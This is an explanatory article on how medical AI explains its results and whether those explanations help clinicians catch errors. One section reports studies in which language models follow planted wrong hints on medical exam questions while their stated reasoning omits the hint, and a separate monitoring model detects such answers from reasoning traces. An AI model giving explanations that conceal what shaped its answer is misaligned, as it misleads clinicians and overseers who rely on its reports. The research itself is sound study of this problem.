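φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's result when it has only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs such as SHAP, the most popular one, generally estimate the credits or use shortcuts.

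The bars are easy to misread. Without A, the model would put the patient's risk at 30%, not the 40% that A's credit of 20 points suggests. This is because A and B together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method credits half of those points to B, even though all 20 would disappear without A.

Most models can't accept a blank input, so the explanation software fills it with values from a reference group. In the pathology study, this group was 200 image patches without tumour. Using a different group can change how much credit each input gets, even for the same patient and model.

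Shapley values describe how a model's prediction depends on its inputs, which may have little to do with how changing those inputs would affect the patient. For the pneumonia model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, Shapley values would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. This would be faithful to the model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma would be dangerously wrong.

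### Similar cases, small changes and clinical signs

Software can also explain a result by showing similar cases. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers before it gives a score, and the software finds the stored pictures whose lists are closest to the new picture's. For the woman with the mole, the dermatologist might see five earlier lesions, four of which turned out to be melanomas. The dermatologist can judge how similar the lesions look, but can't tell whether the network matched them because of, for example, the shape of the mole or a ring of surgical ink in all the pictures. In most systems the network doesn't use these cases to calculate its score, so they are only indirect evidence of how it reached 83%.

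A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the result. In the Shapley example, suppose a hospital treats any risk above 25% as high. Without A the risk falls from 60% to 30%, which is still high, but without B it falls to 20%. The explanation is that the model would have rated the patient as low risk if B had been absent. Counterfactuals are unusually easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and run it again. But several small changes might each change the result, and the software may show only one. Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because changes too slight for a person to see can sometimes change a network's answer. The software has to search for changes that look realistic and mean something to a doctor.

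Concept-based models make clinical signs part of the calculation. *MICA* (Bie, Luo and Chen, 2024) describes one for skin lesions. A neural network first estimates whether the picture shows signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil, and a simple weighted sum then turns those estimates into a diagnosis. The reader sees which signs the system found and how much each contributed. The weighted sum is faithful by design, because the diagnosis depends only on the estimates. The first step is still a black box, so the network could have inferred the veil from something else in the picture.

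### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change completely.

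Maps from Grad-CAM changed, as did maps from the plain gradient method, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. But maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A doctor could have found such a map convincing because it followed the outline of the lesion, even though it would have looked nearly the same for a network that had not learned to recognize lesions.

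Later work made the failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed. If a picture has a single object, trained and untrained networks may both produce an outline of it because there is little else to highlight.

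Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on both of their chest X-ray networks in 2026, and the Grad-CAM maps passed easily. This shows that the maps depended on what the networks had learned, but such maps can still highlight the wrong areas.

### Erasing what the map highlights

A more direct test is to remove the parts of the picture that the map ranks highest and see how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than it does when the researchers remove parts at random.

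When researchers test a heat map by removing parts of an image, the result depends heavily on how they remove them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heat-map methods on breast MRI scans. They averaged the network's confidence as they removed parts of the scan, so a lower score means a more faithful map. When they blacked out the parts, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random removal 0.355, which suggests the map was almost worthless. The scores were 0.336 and 0.512 when they made the network ignore the same parts instead, which suggests the map was fairly good.

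The likely reason is that black patches make a scan look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence drops sharply wherever the patches are placed. Poolpol and colleagues consider the second method more reliable. They also found that maps with quite different scores could highlight the same lesion, so a doctor could not have told by looking which maps were more faithful. Their network was right on only 57% of the test scans, but a faithful explanation should describe what a network did whether or not its answer was correct.

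### Comparing maps with doctors' markings

Many studies instead test whether a heat map highlights the area a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. A second group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely radiologists agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

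A poor match can be due to either the network or the map. The network was excellent at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of its map was on the device only 36% of the time. It may have identified patients with devices from something else in the X-ray, in which case the map could be faithful, or it may have used the device, in which case the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

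Other studies report much closer matches. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the heat map's hottest point was on the lesion in 91% of cases across 912 images. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 chest X-ray maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. But the network had classified all 100 of those X-rays correctly, so the rating can't show whether maps for misclassified X-rays look equally plausible.

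Chapagai and colleagues tested this on two networks trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in the United States. They ran both networks on new X-rays from the same source, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one finding. At Stanford, the hottest point on the better network's Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists.

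The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest takes up, so a map with evenly spread heat scores 1. If plausible maps accompany correct results, correct positive findings should score higher than false alarms. For the better network, this score separated the two no better than chance at the American hospitals, with AUCs of 0.484 and 0.487. In Hanoi its AUC was 0.618, compared with 0.685 for the network's own confidence. Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01, and for this network in Hanoi it made the detector worse.

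In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that the better network flagged were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most centred on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. At the hospital where the network was trained, choosing by the map was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a finding, and that this evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct result. Their measure is crude, since a map that highlighted the wrong lung would get a perfect score. They also didn't ask radiologists to use the maps, who might notice something the measure misses. Still, their study is strong evidence against treating a sensible-looking heat map as a sign that the result is correct.

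### Do the methods agree with each other?

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* reported that explanation tools for cancer pathology "cannot agree on what matters most". It was based on da Silva's June paper, which has less dramatic results.

The paper used a public collection of 220,026 small image patches from the lymph nodes of people with breast cancer. Three neural networks learned to detect tumour in them, and several explanation methods then produced heat maps. On 2,847 patches, da Silva compared the maps with pathologists' outlines, measuring overlap as the area inside both regions divided by the area inside either. To measure faithfulness, da Silva replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 100 steps with the image's average value and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability of tumour. Higher scores are better on both measures.

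| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Faithfulness (average of three networks) | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a refined Grad-CAM) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Yesil Science concluded that developers must choose between maps that look right to people and maps that are faithful to the model. Of the five methods, only SHAP supports this conclusion, because it ranked first for faithfulness and third for overlap. The other four ranked in the same order on both measures, and Grad-CAM++ ranked first for overlap and second for faithfulness.

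The maps also agreed with each other fairly well. When two maps highlight equal areas, the paper's measure of agreement is the share of each area that overlaps the other. The average ranged from 0.52 for the least similar pair of methods to 0.71 for the most similar. The paper describes Grad-CAM++, SHAP and averaged LIME as converging, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of them highlight. Even at 0.71, more than a quarter of each highlighted area would lie outside the other, which could matter if a pathologist is trying to check that part.

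The comparison with pathologists used tumour patches from a single collection, and only those the networks had classified correctly, so it can't show what the maps look like when a network is wrong. The faithfulness ranking might also change if the test removed pixels differently, as the ranking for breast MRI did. Pathologists have little other evidence. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (March 2026) that the validity of heat maps for whole pathology slides "has barely been investigated".

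Computing time also affects the choice of method. A slide contains 10,000 to 50,000 patches, so Grad-CAM++ could explain all of them in 10 to 50 minutes on one processor, while SHAP would take 39 to 197 hours. A hospital could realistically use the most faithful method in the table only on selected patches.

### Reasons written by a language model

MYCIN explained its answers in full sentences by printing the rules it had followed. A language model can also explain its answer in full sentences, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, a word or part of a word at a time. Many models first write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response for the user. The trace can affect the answer because each new word depends on the words before it. But both the trace and the response may leave out other things that affected the answer.

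Researchers test whether an explanation shows what the model actually did by adding a cue to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the stated reasons mention it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that such cues could change answers without appearing in the explanations.

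Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. The models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. A subtler cue, making option B the correct answer to every worked example, had almost no effect on the models' choices.

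The same researchers also tested whether the models' stated reasons affected their answers. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This suggests that the stated reasons had little effect, but it could also be because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that loses one can still use the rest. Redundant clues might also help explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 exam questions, found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones.

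*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 8,627 questions. The cue was either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the assertion. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which the model chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

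The researchers checked whether GPT-5.4's responses to 1,153 of the questions mentioned the cue. The responses left out the assertion 87% of the time and the invented claim 52% of the time. Leaving out the assertion is more worrying, because the model chose the wrong option in 61% of those cases. When a response didn't mention the invented claim, the model had almost always ignored it, and chose the wrong option only 2% of the time.

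The reasoning traces of two other models, which the researchers could read in full, mentioned the cue much more often, 81% to 98% of the time. Given one model's traces and guidance on what to look for, a separate language model caught 78% of the answers that a cue had corrupted and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From responses alone, it caught at most 32%. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full traces, so a hospital usually has only the responses to check.

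Even a full trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small open model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace short at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the cue, and let the model finish. The more of the trace they kept, the more likely the model was to reach the planted answer, so the cue had affected the reasoning even though the trace never mentioned it.

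According to *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), medical models that handle both images and text tend to rely more on the text they receive than on the image. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could therefore determine how a model reads an X-ray, even if the model's explanation describes only the X-ray.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones when decisions have serious consequences. She reasoned that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would be the same as the model and nobody would need the model. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

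Her case is strongest where each input already has a clear meaning, such as age or a test result. In one of her examples, a list of three if-then rules uses age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used and whose formula was secret. With a model like this, a doctor or defendant can find a mistake in the inputs, such as a wrong age, and work out how much it changed the result.

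The usual objection to simple models is that they don't work for images and free text. A pixel has no medical meaning by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. The meaning of a word depends on context, so a simple model that counts the word "lupus" in a patient's notes would treat "no history of lupus" as a sign of the disease. Neural networks handle such data well because they combine the inputs in millions of ways, which is also why nobody can follow the calculation.

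For images, Rudin and her colleagues changed how the network is built. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures and calculates the result from the similarities. Unlike a system that looks up similar cases afterwards, it uses the comparisons it shows to reach its result. The pathology paper by da Silva describes ProtoPNet's accuracy as competitive, but notes that developers must redesign and retrain a network to use it. This is a serious obstacle for a hospital whose software already has regulatory approval. ProtoPNet also uses a neural network to decide which parts are similar, so a person still can't follow the whole calculation.

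Concept-based models are a similar compromise, and the loss of accuracy can be small. Bie and colleagues compared their skin-lesion model, which diagnoses from clinical signs, with a version that could bypass them. On three collections of skin images, the restricted model had AUCs of 0.841, 0.977 and 0.759, and the unrestricted one had 0.856, 0.982 and 0.759. The main drawback is that experts have to label the signs in the training images as well as the diagnosis. The model can also use only the signs that somebody chose to include. But if it reports a blue-white veil that a dermatologist doesn't see on the mole, the dermatologist can correct that entry and the model will recalculate the diagnosis.

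## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong results?

A dermatologist who can correct a model's list of clinical signs still has to notice that the list is wrong. To test whether doctors notice such errors, researchers have them diagnose cases with and without explanations, including some that the software gets wrong.

Doctors' overall accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help them catch wrong results, because it also depends on how often they accept correct ones. Following a wrong result is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor accepts 68 of the 80 correct results and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If she reaches the right diagnosis whenever she rejects a wrong result, she gets 78 cases right. Now suppose explanations make her more willing to accept results, whether right or wrong, so that she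 accepts 76 correct results and 14 wrong ones. She gets 82 cases right, but she catches only six of the software's errors instead of ten.

### Biased advice and melanoma

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on an experiment that gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model. Explanations in the form of heat maps did not significantly offset the effect of the bias on the clinicians' diagnoses, although Amann and colleagues expect explanations to expose this kind of error.

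In 2024, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose moles and melanomas in three phases. The clinicians worked first unaided, then with a diagnosis from the researchers' melanoma software, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation, which included outlines of clinical signs on the photograph. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the explanation added, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

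When the software was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. So the explanations may have increased overreliance or made no difference, but they are unlikely to have reduced it by much.

The explanations did make clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the software. Chanda and colleagues report average increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust. These figures make the changes look larger than they were because they average the percentage change for each image, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. Average scores rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. In the last phase, the software also showed the certainty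 of each prediction, but clinicians trusted low-certainty predictions as much as high-certainty ones. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the software's diagnosis. Across both phases with software, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't.

The same group got a better result a year later. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 pictures, half of them melanomas, while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw the pictures first with the software's diagnosis and then again with explanations. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

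The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The software was more accurate. It showed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier version had shown every sign it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while the clinicians in the first study had to rate their confidence and trust for every picture. All of these changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The dermatologists had also already seen each picture before they saw the explanation, and a second look alone might have helped. The researchers doubt this, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember individual images poorly.

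Much of the improvement probably came from the dermatologists accepting correct predictions more often. Across the 753 cases in the eye-tracking analysis, their agreement with the software rose from 85.5% to 87.4% when they saw explanations. If they had mainly been catching more errors, agreement should have fallen.

The eye-tracking data also suggest that doctors look at explanations only briefly. When the software gave only a diagnosis, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per picture if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. With explanations, these averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. At about 0.31 seconds per fixation, that is an extra second or less per picture. For wrong predictions alone, eye movements did not differ significantly between the two phases.

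### Four displays for family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in one experiment. The study included an experiment with 153 primary care physicians and another with 623 lay people, who followed the software more readily when it was wrong. The preprint came out in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

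The physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays:

- the software's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map of the areas that contributed to the diagnosis
- similar pictures of patients who had the predicted disease
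- written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

The similar pictures all showed the disease that the software had predicted, so they could support its answer but never suggest a different one. The written reasons could not describe how the software reached its diagnosis, because an image network chose the disease and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote a case for it. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and a newer model might write more accurate or more persuasive reasons.

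Each physician saw 12 cases, which the researchers selected so that the software would be right in about 79%. Most cases came from four diseases that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. In the preprint, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without the software and about 33% with it, a gain of 21.5 percentage points. The correct disease was among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time without the software and about 60% with it.

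A physician who simply copied the software's answer would have been right about 79% of the time. The physicians included the right disease in their lists of three only 60% of the time, so in at least about a fifth of all cases they left it off even though the software had named it. Underreliance on the software therefore made their diagnoses much less accurate.

The explanations did not fix this. Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with written reasons. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures in its report on the journal version. The difference was not statistically significant, and the preprint's confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. These results support the conclusion that the written reasons added no measurable accuracy, but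 not that they did harm, although Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, says that clinicians performed best with only a prediction.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist bad advice by checking it against what they know. That may be true, but the task was a poor test of it, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong guess with the software's wrong answer gets the same score, even though the software misled her.

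The researchers' other measure has a similar problem, because it partly reflects skill. A participant counts as deferential if all of their correct answers came in cases where the software was also right. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the software completely, and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of those cases right, would get them all wrong about three-quarters of the time and could easily count as deferential. Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with, and that 320 medical students who did the same task were more often deferential than the physicians. Both findings could be partly due to the definition.

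The written reasons did clearly help in one way, by bringing physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. Without the software, the correlation between the two was 0.084, so confidence was almost no guide to whether a physician was right. With written reasons, the correlation was 0.494. Confidence stayed in line with accuracy even when the software was wrong, while the other explanations made the match worse in those cases. Heat maps also made physicians more confident, but did not bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

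This could matter more in a clinic than it did in the experiment. A family doctor who suspects she is wrong can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. The participants could do neither, so we can only guess whether doctors who can better tell when they might be wrong would make better decisions.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The best result for written explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

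One group worked without help. The others received text from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard output gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely diseases in order, each with a short justification. The chain of thought went step by step from the findings to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard output. Those who received the standard output or the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

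The comparison isn't quite fair because asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. The table below shows how often GPT-4's first diagnosis was right and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
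|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. It clearly helped more than the list of five diagnoses, but not more than the standard output. Radiologists followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or the standard output. The step-by-step group did better than the standard-output group because GPT-4 gave it more correct diagnoses and the radiologists accepted more of them.

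The radiologists' response to faulty reasoning also casts doubt on whether they checked it. They followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses that came with correct step-by-step reasoning, and 94% of those that came with incorrect reasoning. If they had been judging the diagnoses by the reasoning, they should have followed fewer when it was incorrect. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and hardly needed the text.

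The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's changing accuracy in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and radiologists still did best with the step-by-step format. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with the standard output, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. As Spitzer and colleagues point out, this second check also excludes the cases where advice could have made the most difference.

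The list of five did badly, which is surprising because it resembles the way doctors are taught to think. In seven of the 20 cases its first disease was wrong, and in three of those seven the right one was further down. Radiologists mostly chose the first disease anyway. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop looking for diseases that aren't on it. The step-by-step text named one disease and left the reader free to think of others. It was only slightly shorter than the list, at about 190 words to 210, and the groups rated their advice as similarly helpful.

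GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format and five in the standard one, so a few different misleading scans could have changed the figures for wrong advice a lot. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those it advised.

### Outlines on a brain scan

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. An earlier version of the trial paper describes the same design under a title with a different emphasis, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

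The trial involved 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, who were medical trainees or doctors from other specialties. Each checked 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They did this three times, in separate sessions and in random order: once without software, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. The software's advice was right in 80% of cases.

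According to Gaube and colleagues, readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. They tended to reject correct advice when they were very unsure. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved accuracy and confidence, especially in difficult cases where the patient had a bleed.

The headline figure in Yesil's report is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time without help, this would mean being right about 88% of the time. But the figure compares correct advice with annotations to no advice, so it combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations, and it leaves out the cases in which the software was wrong. Readers could easily mistake it for the effect of the explanations alone, which must be smaller unless the prediction was useless without them.

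The finding about underreliance depends partly on how often the software is right. Its predictions are correct for 40 of 50 scans and wrong for 10. A doctor who rejects 15% of the correct predictions makes six mistakes, while one who follows half of the wrong ones makes five. As software improves, doctors have more correct advice to reject and fewer errors to catch. An explanation that only makes them more trusting will therefore look better in a study of average accuracy, even though the extra trust doesn't help patients whose scans the software got wrong.

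Annotations are also more useful for confirming a bleed than for finding one the software missed. When software marks a small bright patch, a doctor can look at the patch and decide whether it's blood. If the software misses a bleed, it marks nothing, and the unmarked scan may reassure her that there is no bleed.

### Why the results differ

Doctors seem to benefit most when an explanation directs them to something they can check themselves, such as the brain-scan annotations, the outlined signs in the melanoma studies, or the history of lupus in the Boston case. GPT-4V's reasons for its rash diagnoses often relied on features that were unclear in the photograph, which gave the reader less to check.

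Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. Whether a scan shows bleeding is a yes-or-no question, and a doctor who sees the bleed can answer it. The family doctors had to choose among hundreds of diseases from one photograph. Many of them may not have known what skin lymphoma looks like, in which case no description of its features could have helped them judge whether the software was right.

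It is less clear how expertise changes the effect. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained most from explanations. Those who rarely used a dermoscope were the most accurate group when given only a diagnosis, and they lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The follow-up found no link between experience and benefit, though it measured experience by years of practice instead of how often clinicians used a dermoscope. In the brain-scan trial, the less experienced readers in particular rated annotated advice more useful than predictions alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study of annotated chest X-rays that also suggested doctors outside radiology may benefit most.

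One possible explanation is that inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from good advice but are the least able to recognise bad advice. Whether the software helps them overall then depends on how often it is right. A study of ten readers supports the idea that inexperienced doctors are less able to recognise bad advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that well-written reasons from a language model made radiology readers more likely to take correct advice, but possibly also more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers thought expertise might protect readers from persuasive mistakes.

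Doctors with similar training can also react differently to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. The software's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When the software also explained its predictions by comparing the image with typical examples, some sonographers did worse than with the prediction alone. The explanations raised their confidence but did not significantly change how much they relied on the software. In both melanoma studies, a large minority of participants also became less accurate with explanations. A hospital therefore cannot use an average gain of two or three points to predict much about how explanations will affect a particular doctor.

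None of these experiments put doctors under the pressure of a clinic. The radiologists in Spitzer's study could take as long as they liked. In the brain-scan trial, correct annotated advice saved readers an average of 1.8 seconds compared with no advice, a difference that may have been due to chance. A doctor in a crowded emergency department might skip 190 words of reasoning but glance at an outline on a scan.

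Participants in the experiments also saw errors far more often than a doctor using good software would. The software failed in about one case in five, often enough to keep them on their guard. If it failed once in 50 cases, doctors might go weeks without seeing a mistake and stop reading the explanations. But a doctor who used the same system every day could learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can do in 12 or 16 cases.

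### Diagnosing before seeing the answer

The remedy researchers recommend most often is for doctors to make their own diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of the conditions to each order. In the human-first version, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In the AI-first version, they saw the software's answer from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with that answer hidden, so both versions had two rounds of decisions.

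Seeing the software's answer first generally increased the share of participants who deferred to it. Among physicians, the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, for those who received written explanations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order leaves about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, for physicians or for lay people. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's, and they report that the AI-first order led to worse outcomes when the software was wrong.

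Their reasoning is plausible. A doctor who has already written "eczema" needs a reason to change it, whereas one who starts from the software's "Lyme disease" may look at the rash for signs of Lyme disease. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on other diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first impression, and made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may resist a correct suggestion as stubbornly as a wrong one. If underreliance is the more harmful mistake, as it was for the brain scans, committing first could make doctors better at catching errors but reduce overall accuracy.

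Radiologists had a similar experience with older programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. People usually blame the technology for those programs' disappointing results. In the study behind AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues think radiologists may also have relied too much on the marks, or doubted correct first readings because of them. They recommend that radiologists read the scan unaided and record their impression before seeing the software's result. They also want training that covers the software's common mistakes and uses real disagreements between radiologists and software as teaching cases.

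Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the explanation to the doctor's first diagnosis. If the software agrees, it could show a short reason. If it disagrees, it could show similar cases or findings that conflict with its answer. If the disagreement changes the doctor's mind, that could trigger a second human opinion. Dermatologists in the eye-tracking study looked longer at pictures when they disagreed with the software, so extra evidence would reach them when they were most likely to use it. This wouldn't help when the doctor and the software make the same mistake, because the doctor would have no reason to look again.

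Recording the first diagnosis would also let a hospital measure how the software affects its own doctors. Once biopsies or later scans had established the correct diagnoses, the hospital could count how often doctors abandoned a right answer because of the software and how often they abandoned a wrong one. It could then compare these counts for doctors who saw explanations and doctors who saw only the prediction.

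## What happens when results reach patients before a clinician has reviewed them?

A hospital can measure how software affects its doctors only if a doctor sees the result. Many patients now read a result before their doctor does, usually on a phone, and decide for themselves whether to worry, wait or call someone. The doctor may call the next day, but if the answer came from a chatbot or an app, a doctor may never learn of it.

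### Portals, chatbots and apps

American patients usually get test results through a portal, a website or app connected to their medical record. The federal information-blocking rule, which took effect in April 2021 under the 21st Century Cures Act, forbids hospitals and doctors to interfere unreasonably with access to electronic health records. A hospital that held back every biopsy report for a week so that doctors could phone first would risk breaking the rule. A doctor can withhold a result that might endanger a patient's life or physical safety, but not one that might only cause distress. Many hospitals therefore post results as soon as they are final, so a patient can learn late at night that she has cancer from a report that a pathologist wrote for another doctor.

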